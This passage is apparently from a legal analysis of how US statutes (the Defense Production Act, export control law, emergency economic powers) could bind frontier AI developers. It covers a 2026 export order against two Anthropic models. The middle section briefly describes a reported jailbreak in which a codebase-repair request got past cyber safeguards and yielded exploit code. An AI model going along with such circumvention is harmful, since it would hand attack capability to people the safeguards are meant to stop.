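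| Coast Guard | Ports and US-flagged ships | Cybersecurity plans under a 2025 rule |
| Banking regulators | Banks and some of their suppliers | Security standards and examinations |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Hospitals, insurers and contractors that handle patient data | The health privacy law's security rule |

These agencies could require an operator to test an AI system before it controls a pipeline valve, limit what the system can access, or ensure a human can override it. As with the FCC's license conditions, these requirements would affect the developer only through its customer, the operator.

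Two of the powers can extend to AI developers. The health privacy law requires a developer that processes patient records for a hospital to protect those records. Banking regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks, which might include a developer whose model helps process accounts. But these powers are meant to protect patient data and bank operations, so neither would easily support a general standard for securing model weights. A developer could also avoid the duty by giving up that work.

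Some sectors have weaker rules. In March 2023, the EPA told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected public water systems, under its existing inspection rules. Three states and two water industry groups challenged the policy in court, objecting that the agency was adding a cybersecurity duty to inspection rules written for something else. The Eighth Circuit suspended the policy in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. A new requirement for AI in water plants would probably face the same objection.

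## The Defense Production Act: reports, priorities and voluntary agreements

For about a year, the federal government used the Defense Production Act to demand test results that the 2022 cyber reporting law wouldn't require developers to disclose, such as evidence that an unreleased model can attack a hospital. Congress passed the Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the President could direct industry toward military needs.

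Three powers in the Defense Production Act matter most for frontier AI safety rules. Section 705 lets the President obtain information. Title I lets the President put government orders ahead of other customers' orders and allocate materials, services and facilities. Section 708 lets competitors make agreements that antitrust law might otherwise forbid.

### Whether the Act is in force

The Act was in force at the start of December 2026, but most of it was due to expire on December 11. Congress has always passed it for limited periods and has renewed it at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Most of it lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it that November until January 30, 2026. The annual defense law then extended it to September 30, 2026. A stopgap spending law that Trump signed on September 2 extended it to December 11 without changing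 the Act's powers (Congressional Record (2026)).

Another extension seemed likely but not certain. Congress had not agreed on a new stopgap by November 30, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House was preparing for one that would run to March 31.

A lapse would affect the three powers differently. Section 708 has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), but Title I does. Whether Section 705 would expire is less clear, because its text grants the information power for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect, but the expiry clause does not list it as an exception. A budget dispute unrelated to AI could therefore remove the legal basis for a reporting rule for AI developers, or at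 least put it in doubt.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by August (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). An amendment filed in June with the House Rules Committee (2026) would add similar changes to the annual defense bill, which Congress had not finished by early December.

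### What counts as "national defense"

The Act defines national defense as programs for military and energy production or construction, military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space, "and any directly related activity". The definition also includes emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

Congress added energy to this list in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. The Act's definition of critical infrastructure expressly covers "cyber-based" systems, so protecting the power grid from an AI agent fits the current text fairly easily, though it would have been much harder to fit into the 1950 version. A developer could still object that the list covers *programs*, and that a general worry about AI is not a program. The government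 could answer by tying its demand to a program it already runs, such as its work defending infrastructure from hackers.

Presidents have used the Act broadly. It supported medical supplies during the pandemic and clean energy under Biden, and in October 2026 the Trump administration used it to try to increase fuel production (CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*). In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticizes an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". But many of these uses were subsidies under Title III, and companies don't usually sue over money they are free to refuse. These subsidies are therefore little evidence of how far a court would let the President compel a company that objects.

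The three powers fit the sample duties unevenly:

| Duty | Section 705 | Title I | Section 708 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Good fit | Poor fit | Only by agreement |
| Test | Existing results; access to the model is doubtful | Only as part of a government purchase | Only by agreement |
| Secure | Can ask about security, not set a standard | Only as part of a government purchase | Only by agreement |
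| Withhold | No | Very doubtful | Only by agreement |

### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

The reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order applied to "dual-use foundation models", roughly meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Under the order's temporary thresholds, a model counted if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps), or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences.

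Companies also had to report large computing clusters, meaning connected machines in one data center with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at that limit would reach the main threshold for models, 10²⁶ operations, in 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs are less efficient, so a few weeks is more realistic. The government would therefore have learned about most clusters capable of training such a model, even if their owners had not yet tried.

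The order required companies to report the results of relevant tests, but it did not require them to run any safety tests. A developer that tested less could therefore have had less to report.

The Commerce Department first sent individual companies mandatory surveys. Its Bureau of Industry and Security conducted a pilot survey in 2024 and proposed a permanent rule on September 11 of that year. A company would have had to notify the bureau each quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquired a computing cluster above the rule's threshold, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about training, security and test results, which the company would have had to answer within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

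Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Commerce never finished the rule. No court ruled on the program, so its legality is unresolved. The question still matters because section 705 has not changed and any President could try again while it is in force.

### Was the reporting duty legal?

Critics including the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, objected that the Act is about production and that earlier surveys under section 705 had each covered an industry at a single point in time. Others argued that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI called the objections about production and emergencies "legally dubious", but considered the ongoing duty to report unusual.

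The emergency objection is the weakest, because section 705 doesn't require an emergency.

The production objection is stronger, but it would also rule out studies that the Act expressly covers. Section 705 allows the government to collect information "necessary or appropriate" to administering the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Such a study can find that an industry is vulnerable without leading to more production. The Bureau of Industry and Security assessed the AI sector as early as 1994, and in 2022 it completed a study of information technology supply chains. Questions about who is training large models, on which computers, and how well developers protect the weights fit this practice.

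Requiring companies to report the results of tests for biological misuse is harder to justify under the Act. Those results describe the danger of a product rather than the industry's ability to supply the military. Commerce argued that the government needs safe and reliable models if it is to depend on them for defense. That argument is convincing for a model that hackers can easily manipulate, but less so for one that works perfectly and helps a terrorist. In that case, the government could cite homeland security, which is part of the Act's definition of national defense.

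The snapshot objection has the most support in past practice. In 1992, President George H.W. Bush said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on industry would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. The government still normally uses section 705 for one-time surveys. In November 2026, it announced a survey of about 500 companies on barriers to additive manufacturing (3D printing) (Newsroom America).

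The text of section 705 permits more than the government has used it for. It lets the President act "by regulation" and require reports and record-keeping. Regulations usually create continuing duties, and nothing in the section limits the government to one report per company. However, the section also requires someone in authority to first define the scope and purpose of each inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. An indefinite duty to report on an "ongoing basis" is hard to describe as a defined inquiry. Commerce's proposed rule, with its fixed topics and quarterly schedule, was easier to defend than the order, and a rule with an end date would be easier still.

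The major questions doctrine probably wouldn't defeat a rule like this, because Congress expressly gave the President power to demand reports. A court would most likely uphold the questions about computing power and security, but might uphold or strike down those about the biological tests.

A new rule could also require the 72-hour incident report. Unlike the cyber reporting law, section 705 isn't limited to what happens to a company's own systems, so the President could ask OpenAI about an attack by its agents on someone else. The penalty for willful refusal is a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term would worry its executives.

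The Act is a weak basis for giving a federal evaluator access to a model before release. Section 705 allows inspection of a person's "premises or property", and a model on a company's servers is arguably property, but running thousands of experiments on it goes well beyond the usual meaning of inspection. Even if a court allowed the experiments under Section 705, the developer could release the model before they were finished.

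### Whether Title I can stop a model

One of the two powers in Title I, the *priorities* power, lets the government require a company to accept a contract and perform it before its other work. During the pandemic, federal agencies used it to get masks and ventilators on the government's timetable. In a crisis, they might use it to make a cloud provider run the military's computing jobs first.

The priorities power lets the government require companies to deliver goods and services, so it is an odd basis for stopping them from developing a model. In theory, the government could order so much work from a developer that no computing power was left for a new model. But it would have to pay for all of that work, and a court would probably recognize that the orders were meant to block the model.

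The *allocations* power is more promising. It lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he considers necessary for national defense. The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways to use Title I to create a partial licensing system. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that meet its safety requirements, or order developers that don't meet them to give priority to other work.

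The Act's past use and current regulations both give this idea some support. During the Korean War, the government used the Act to limit civilian use of steel, copper and aluminum. Commerce's regulations now provide for directives that make a company stop or reduce production of an item.

But those limits were meant to save scarce supplies for defense. The same regulations allow allocation only when supply is insufficient and priority orders would either fail to fix the shortage or badly disrupt the normal economy. Under the Act, the President can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply.

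Chips could satisfy these conditions in a real shortage. A finished model almost certainly couldn't, because a developer can easily copy it and the army can use it at the same time as other customers. Withholding a model from the public would therefore free up only the chips that run it. If a President cited that reason while talking about cyberattacks, a court might question the order's real purpose.

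The government has not used the allocations power since the end of the Cold War. An order keeping a frontier model off the market would have vast economic significance and would rest on general wording in a long-unused power. The Supreme Court has often ruled against the government in cases with these features. The government's best hope would be the three justices who favor a national security exception to the major questions doctrine, but it would still have to explain what it was allocating.

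H.R. 7688 would make this use harder by allowing the President to use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill would also limit control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

### The threat against Anthropic

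In the best-known dispute involving Title I and a frontier developer, the government wanted fewer restrictions on a model. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly gave Anthropic a few days to agree. The Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused. The designation would shut Anthropic out of defense work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused and said the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The government went ahead with the designation and does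 not appear to have issued an order under the Act.

Whether such an order would have been legal depends on what it demanded. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote in *Lawfare* that the government would have a harder time defending a demand to retrain the model than a demand to supply the existing model on different terms.

| Order to the developer | Likely result |
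|---|---|
| Serve the military before other customers, on the usual terms | Probably valid |
| Supply the same model without certain usage limits | Uncertain |
| Retrain the model so that it stops refusing certain requests | Probably invalid |

The government would base the second order on its power to "require acceptance" of a contract. That power would achieve little if a company could attach any conditions it liked, but the Act grants it "for the purpose of assuring such priority", meaning priority over other contracts. Anthropic was refusing to sell to anyone for certain uses, so it was not putting other customers ahead of the Pentagon.

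Commerce's regulations also help the developer. A company may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could say that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that the phrase refers to terms such as price and delivery, and that Anthropic had already adjusted its policy for some government customers, so the terms were not fixed. Both readings are plausible, and after *Loper Bright* a judge would have to choose the better one.

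Retraining is different because the developer would have to create something it doesn't sell, and the regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. The government might cite President Trump's 2020 order that General Motors, a carmaker, make ventilators. But GM had already begun working on ventilators with a medical company, so the example doesn't show that the government can force an unwilling company to design a new product. A developer could also argue that the government was violating the First Amendment by dictating its model's output.

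The Act's history also counts against the broadest version of the threat. The 1950 law included a power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953. The President can use the Act's remaining powers to buy ahead of other customers, but it would be difficult to argue that they let him take a model and change it.

### Section 708 and agreements to slow down

Suppose five frontier developers think they are moving too fast, but none wants to slow down alone. They agree not to start any training run above a certain size for six months. This might make everyone safer, but it is also the kind of agreement among competitors to limit output that antitrust law exists to prevent, so the companies' lawyers would probably tell them not to sign it.

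Section 708 offers a way around this. A company that a customer, rival or prosecutor accuses of an antitrust violation can defend itself by showing that it acted under an approved voluntary agreement. The procedure has several steps:

1. The President finds that something may directly threaten national defense or the programs that prepare for it.
2. An official to whom he has delegated the power consults the companies and sponsors the agreement, under rules that require government supervision of meetings.
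3. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chairman, finds that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve the purpose.
4. The agreement takes effect, for up to five years at a time, while the Justice Department and the FTC monitor it.

The government is currently using this power. Trump made the necessary finding about munitions in a June 11, 2026 memorandum (The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). The resulting agreements would let arms makers collaborate on production problems. They took about nine months to prepare, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. AI developers therefore could not rely on section 708 for a pause that had to start within a week.

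An opponent could object that these developers, unlike munitions makers, would be agreeing to produce less, and that a pause therefore does not "help provide for the national defense" as section 708 requires. But the text doesn't mention increasing production, and national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. If new models could exploit flaws in power grids faster than anyone could repair them, a six-month delay would plausibly serve that purpose. A pause justified only by the risk that AI will someday escape human control would need a more generous reading of the statute.

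The Attorney General's finding is a practical as well as a legal obstacle, because a full pause would be hard to approve if developers could reduce the danger by sharing test results or agreeing on security standards. The Institute for Law & AI lists both milder agreements as possible uses of section 708, along with a pause or an agreed pace for larger training runs. Shared standards could cover the reporting, testing and security duties without stopping anyone's work, so they seem the most likely place to start.

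The legal protection does not cover anything outside the agreement, so the five developers couldn't use their meetings to fix prices. It also wouldn't protect them from competition authorities in Europe or Asia. Because the agreement is voluntary, the government couldn't use section 708 to make a sixth developer join, even if that company used the six months to overtake the others.

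## Export control law used to withdraw a model at home

The Defense Production Act is a doubtful basis for keeping a model off the market, but the Commerce Department did so in June 2026 using export control law. Its letter to Anthropic led the company to cut off two frontier models for all customers, including Americans. Export control law can therefore work as a domestic safety rule in practice, but it is much less clear that the law permits this use.

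The statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control the export of commercial goods, software and information that also have military uses. Unlike the Defense Production Act, it has no expiry date. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. The bureau keeps a list of controlled items, but an American item that isn't on the list can still need a license because of who will use it or for what purpose (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*).

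### What counts as an export

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Export | Sending or transmitting an item out of the United States in any manner |
| Technology | Information necessary to develop, produce or use an item |
| Release | Letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or exchanging either with a foreign person |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States |
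| Is-informed letter | A letter telling one company that it now needs a license for certain exports |

A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in Seattle, her employer has made a deemed export to India. The rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version a computer runs (Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*).

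Nvidia received an is-informed letter in 2022. Commerce has mostly sent such letters to makers of chips and chip equipment about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations for cyber defense.

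At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to get a license before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply (News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

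Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave Anthropic no details of the technical problem behind the order.

That problem was apparently a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that researchers at Amazon had found in Fable. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

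David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as a request to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

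Anthropic added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, a fact missing from the company's first statement. It said every other model it tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, keeping Fable from foreign spies would have denied them very little. But Anthropic was testing its own product with a lot of money at stake, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

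On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable remained under the order. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after the letter, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

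Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick said Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The biggest legal problem with the letter is that Anthropic's customers use the models remotely and never receive a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that remote use is not a release, because the user sees none of the model's weights, architecture or source code. The bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is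 transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026 (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)).

Commerce's best reply is that foreign labs can copy a model through distillation. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese labs do this. The Harvard essay responds that engineers can also recover source code from object code with a lot of effort, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. This response is convincing for ordinary users, but less so for an account that sends millions of questions to copy the model.

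Weights are a much easier case. A developer that copies them to a data center abroad has exported them, and one that gives a foreign employee access to them has probably made a deemed export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered weights the cleanest fit for export controls, but noted that a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users and might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the model.

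Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", which is only limited support for the government. The regulations cover intangible technology and let the bureau act by letter, but he thought it "far from clear" that using a model remotely counts as an export. His view therefore differs from the Harvard essay's mostly in emphasis.

Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown also pointed to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. The bill would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology, so the House apparently thought existing law did not cover it. But an unenacted bill is only modest evidence of what an older statute means, and members may have just wanted to remove any doubt. The bureau's own opinions are stronger evidence because companies have relied on them for years.

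### Whether the cited provisions fit

Lutnick relied on two provisions, section 744.22(b) of the regulations and section 4817(b)(1) of the Act.

Section 744.22(b) lets the bureau require a license for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to cover every foreign person in the world. The government could argue that a narrower order would not work because a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account under a Canadian name. This is a real difficulty with online services, but the same argument would justify worldwide controls on almost any useful software and leave the word "specific" with very little meaning. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but called a worldwide license requirement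 on these grounds "without precedent".

Section 4817 is a better fit for a worldwide order. It covers emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and it lets Commerce impose interim controls, including by telling one company that it needs a license. But the government first has to identify the technology through an interagency process with public comment. In that process, it must consider whether other countries are developing the technology, how controls would affect American development, and whether controls would stop the technology from spreading. Anthropic's claim about Kimi K2.7, if true, would have counted against the order on both foreign development and whether controls would stop the spread.

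On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed this process (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters don't require one (S&P Global (2026)). That may be sufficient under section 744.22, but it does not explain how Fable and Mythos became identified technologies under section 4817.

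### Controlling the answers instead of the model

Commerce could avoid the problem of release by treating each of a model's answers as the export. If a model explains how to produce a controlled item, the explanation may itself be technology, and the user clearly receives it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the legal definition depends on what the information is, regardless of whether an engineer or a model wrote it. It also argues that the developer would usually be the exporter, because it decides who can use the model and with what safeguards. Civil liability doesn't require intent, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model.

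This reading of the regulations seems right, but it supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. He restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers would help anyone build. Most answers from a general-purpose model, such as a summary of a contract, are not controlled technology. Rozenshtein thought Commerce would have to defend the blanket ban as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. A court would then have to decide the factual dispute about the jailbreak.

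Developers would also find it very hard to comply with the law under this theory. Classifying technical information can take an expert hours, and the result may depend on the recipient's nationality and location. A developer would have to make that judgment about every technical answer, usually without knowing who the user is. Commerce could more sensibly name a few dangerous subjects and require developers to block them. But that would be a rule about filters, and a developer that complied could keep its model on sale.

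### Why no court decided the question

The only lawsuit reported in the sources on the episode came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers. It sued in Washington on June 23. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, and it said that losing Fable threatened its survival (Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It argued that the order exceeded the authority granted by every statute that could support it, and also invoked the major questions doctrine.

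Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, July 7, 2026), so *Legion LegalTech v. United States* ended with all the legal questions undecided.

Legion would have had a hard time challenging the order in court even if it had stayed in force. Section 4821 of the Act exempts Commerce's export control work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including notice and comment and the usual provisions on judicial review, so a company can't get an order struck down just because Commerce gave poor reasons for it. It can still claim that the order is unconstitutional or that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers, but the Supreme Court called the second kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass" in *NRC v. Texas* (2025).

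The exemption may also make *Loper Bright* less useful to a challenger, because that decision relied on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which section 4821 makes inapplicable. The major questions doctrine doesn't depend on that Act, but export control is close to foreign affairs, where the doctrine has the least support on the Court. A challenger would have to persuade the judges that an order with such large effects on American customers was really a domestic measure.

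Is-informed letters are confidential, which makes them even harder to challenge. The text of this one became public only because Bloomberg published it on June 16. If a developer quietly complied with a letter, its customers might never learn why they had lost access to a model.

The developer has strong reasons to negotiate. A willful violation of the Act can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the civil penalty for each violation is the greater of $300,000, before inflation adjustments, or twice the value of the transaction. If Anthropic had kept serving 10,000 foreign users and each counted as one violation, the maximum would have been at least $3 billion. The company had also filed for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier. It called the order disproportionate on June 12, but by the time Legion sued, Anthropic was "grateful to the administration" for working toward a solution. Suing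 might have taken far longer than the 18 days the company needed to reach a deal.

The threat of a letter can influence other developers too. At the government's request, OpenAI released its next models only to a small group of partners on June 26. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary scheme in Trump's June 2 order.

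### Published models and the encryption cases

Export controls do not apply to published information and software, which roughly means anything the public can get and freely pass on. The Harvard essay calls this exclusion a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the controls. That argument looks weak, because many people could use Fable but nobody could download it. The Just Security article on outputs adds that an answer written for one user isn't published either.

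The exclusion matters much more for open-weight models. Once a developer has put a model's weights online without restrictions, the regulations generally don't cover them, however dangerous the model is. Commerce therefore has the most power over models that their developers can still switch off.

The case would be harder if Commerce sent a letter to a developer just before the developer published its model's weights. The developer could claim that the letter was a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it takes place. Courts presume that such bans violate the First Amendment.

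Programmers made this argument in the 1990s, when they needed a license to export strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, 2–1. It reasoned that programmers use source code to communicate ideas, and objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and were not subject to effective court review. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they decided it.

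In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid. Hoefer writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) that the policy debates after these suits settled that the government can control intangible code. This is a fair description of policy, but the courts never settled how far the First Amendment limits those controls.

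A developer would have a weaker claim than Bernstein did. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while a model's weights are billions of numbers that a human reader can barely interpret. In that respect they are more like object code, which the Ninth Circuit panel did not rule on. A court might well conclude that Commerce was regulating what the weights do and apply a more lenient test. But if it treated publishing them as protected speech, an order like the one in June would be hard to defend, because it had no end date and no published standard for granting a license, and the Act allowed very little judicial review.

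### What the law can require of a developer

| Duty | What Commerce can order directly | What it could obtain in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Records and information about exports | Reports of malicious use, as in June |
| Test | Very little | Early access for federal evaluators, which Anthropic offered |
| Secure | No unlicensed release of weights to foreign persons | Agreed safeguards for the model |
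| Withhold | No unlicensed export to foreign persons; remote use is disputed | A staged release to approved customers |

Commerce can get more by negotiating than by issuing a direct order because it can keep the license requirement in place until the developer agrees. This makes export law an effective way to obtain reporting and testing. But the duties bind only the company that accepted them, and their strength depends partly on that company not challenging the government's authority in court.

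The June letter led to the model's withdrawal at home only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. If developers start checking identity documents at sign-up, they could respond to the next letter by cutting off foreign users and continuing to serve Americans. The model would be just as dangerous in American hands, and an American could use it to attack a hospital in Ohio without any export taking place. The Act governs who receives an item, so Commerce can't use it to set how safe a model must be before Americans may use it.

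Other developers also can't tell what would trigger a letter, because Lutnick didn't explain which standard he had applied. Hoefer distinguishes two possible standards. The government could restrict a model only if it adds materially to what adversaries can already do, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive capability. Anthropic's comparison with other models would have been a strong defense under the first standard but irrelevant under the second, which might cover nearly every frontier model.

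Commerce could improve on this by publishing a control with technical thresholds for all developers. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a license, but the license would still be only for exports, so a developer with no foreign users could ignore the requirement.

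## Emergency powers over foreign transactions and technology

Export control law is poorly suited to remote use of a model, because the customer may never receive an export. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most US economic sanctions, avoids this problem because it covers nearly every kind of foreign transaction. Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already restrict certain cloud services. The Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorize tariffs, but the President can still block or prohibit transactions, though only those with a foreign connection. The Act also exempts information, which may include much of what a model produces.

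### A foreign threat, a declared emergency and a foreign interest

The President can use the Act only if three elements are present:

1. There is an unusual and extraordinary threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and all or a substantial part of it comes from abroad.
2. The President has declared a national emergency over that threat.
3. The order concerns a transaction with a foreign element, such as a dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

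The first two are easy for a President to satisfy, since courts almost never second-guess a declaration. As of 2024, the Institute for Law & AI counted 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, and the 1977 Act was the only or main power invoked in 65 of them. A new threat requires a new declaration, according to the text of the 1977 Act published by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office. An emergency declared in 2015 covers cyberattacks from abroad, so an order about foreign models escaping their developers' control would probably need a separate declaration.

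The third element keeps a purely domestic release outside the Act. Suppose an American developer with only American owners sells a model only to Americans and runs it in Virginia. The President could declare an emergency over foreign hackers, but the Act would not let him regulate the sale, because it would involve no foreign party and no property in which a foreigner has an interest.

Few frontier developers are that isolated, and their foreign connections bring parts of the business inside the Act.

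| Foreign element | What the President could probably regulate | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Sales to them, including remote use | Sales to Americans |
| Investors | Their shares and the developer's dealings with them | Probably the developer's other business |
| Cloud users | Their rental of American servers | Training by American companies |
| Suppliers | American purchases and use of their technology | Products with no foreign input |

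The hardest question is whether a foreign investor in an American AI company has an "interest" in its models. The Commerce Department, in the Federal Register's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024), reads "interest" in its technology rules to include any interest, direct or indirect. Japan's SoftBank owns a large stake in OpenAI, so on a literal reading every OpenAI model is property in which a foreign national has an interest. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of a charity incorporated in Illinois. But the charity held its money for the benefit of people abroad, while a shareholder in an ordinary company owns shares and not the company's products. The literal reading would also put nearly every large American company under the President's emergency control, and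 a court would very likely require clearer language from Congress for that.

Sales to foreign customers are a more promising basis for safety rules. The Act lets the President use "licenses", and the Institute for Law & AI suggested that he could require American labs to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad.

### The TikTok and WeChat rulings

The Act bars the President from regulating, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and broadened it in 1994, according to statutory notes published by Justia. The current version applies to any format or medium, including publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs, artworks and news feeds (Great Lakes Customs Law's *Trump Tariff Exemption*).

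In August 2020, President Trump used the Act against two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok and WeChat. The Commerce Department then prohibited app stores from offering the apps and American companies from providing them with services such as hosting. Three federal courts blocked the restrictions before they could shut down either app.

In Washington, Judge Carl Nichols stopped the ban on new TikTok downloads on September 27, hours before it was due to start. The government argued that it was regulating business dealings, not what people said on the app. Nichols thought the ban was the kind of indirect regulation that Congress had ruled out, because it would cut off the exchange of content between Americans and foreigners. In Pennsylvania, three people who made a living from TikTok videos won a similar ruling in October from Judge Wendy Beetlestone, who compared the videos to the films and photographs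 on Congress's list.

The WeChat ruling rested on the First Amendment instead. Judge Laurel Beeler in California found that the ban raised serious questions because many Chinese speakers in the United States could not easily replace the app.

All three rulings were preliminary, and President Biden withdrew the orders in June 2021 before any appeals court had ruled. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025. The decision makes a First Amendment challenge to a ban on a Chinese app look weaker than it did in 2020. But the ruling doesn't weaken the exemption, which limits the President's power under the emergency statute and doesn't affect new laws from Congress.

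### Whether weights and outputs are exempt

A file of model weights is information in an ordinary sense, and Congress exempted "any" information in any format. The exemption lists CD-ROMs, which held software as well as encyclopedias. A developer could add that courts in 2020 read the exemption broadly enough to protect an entire app.

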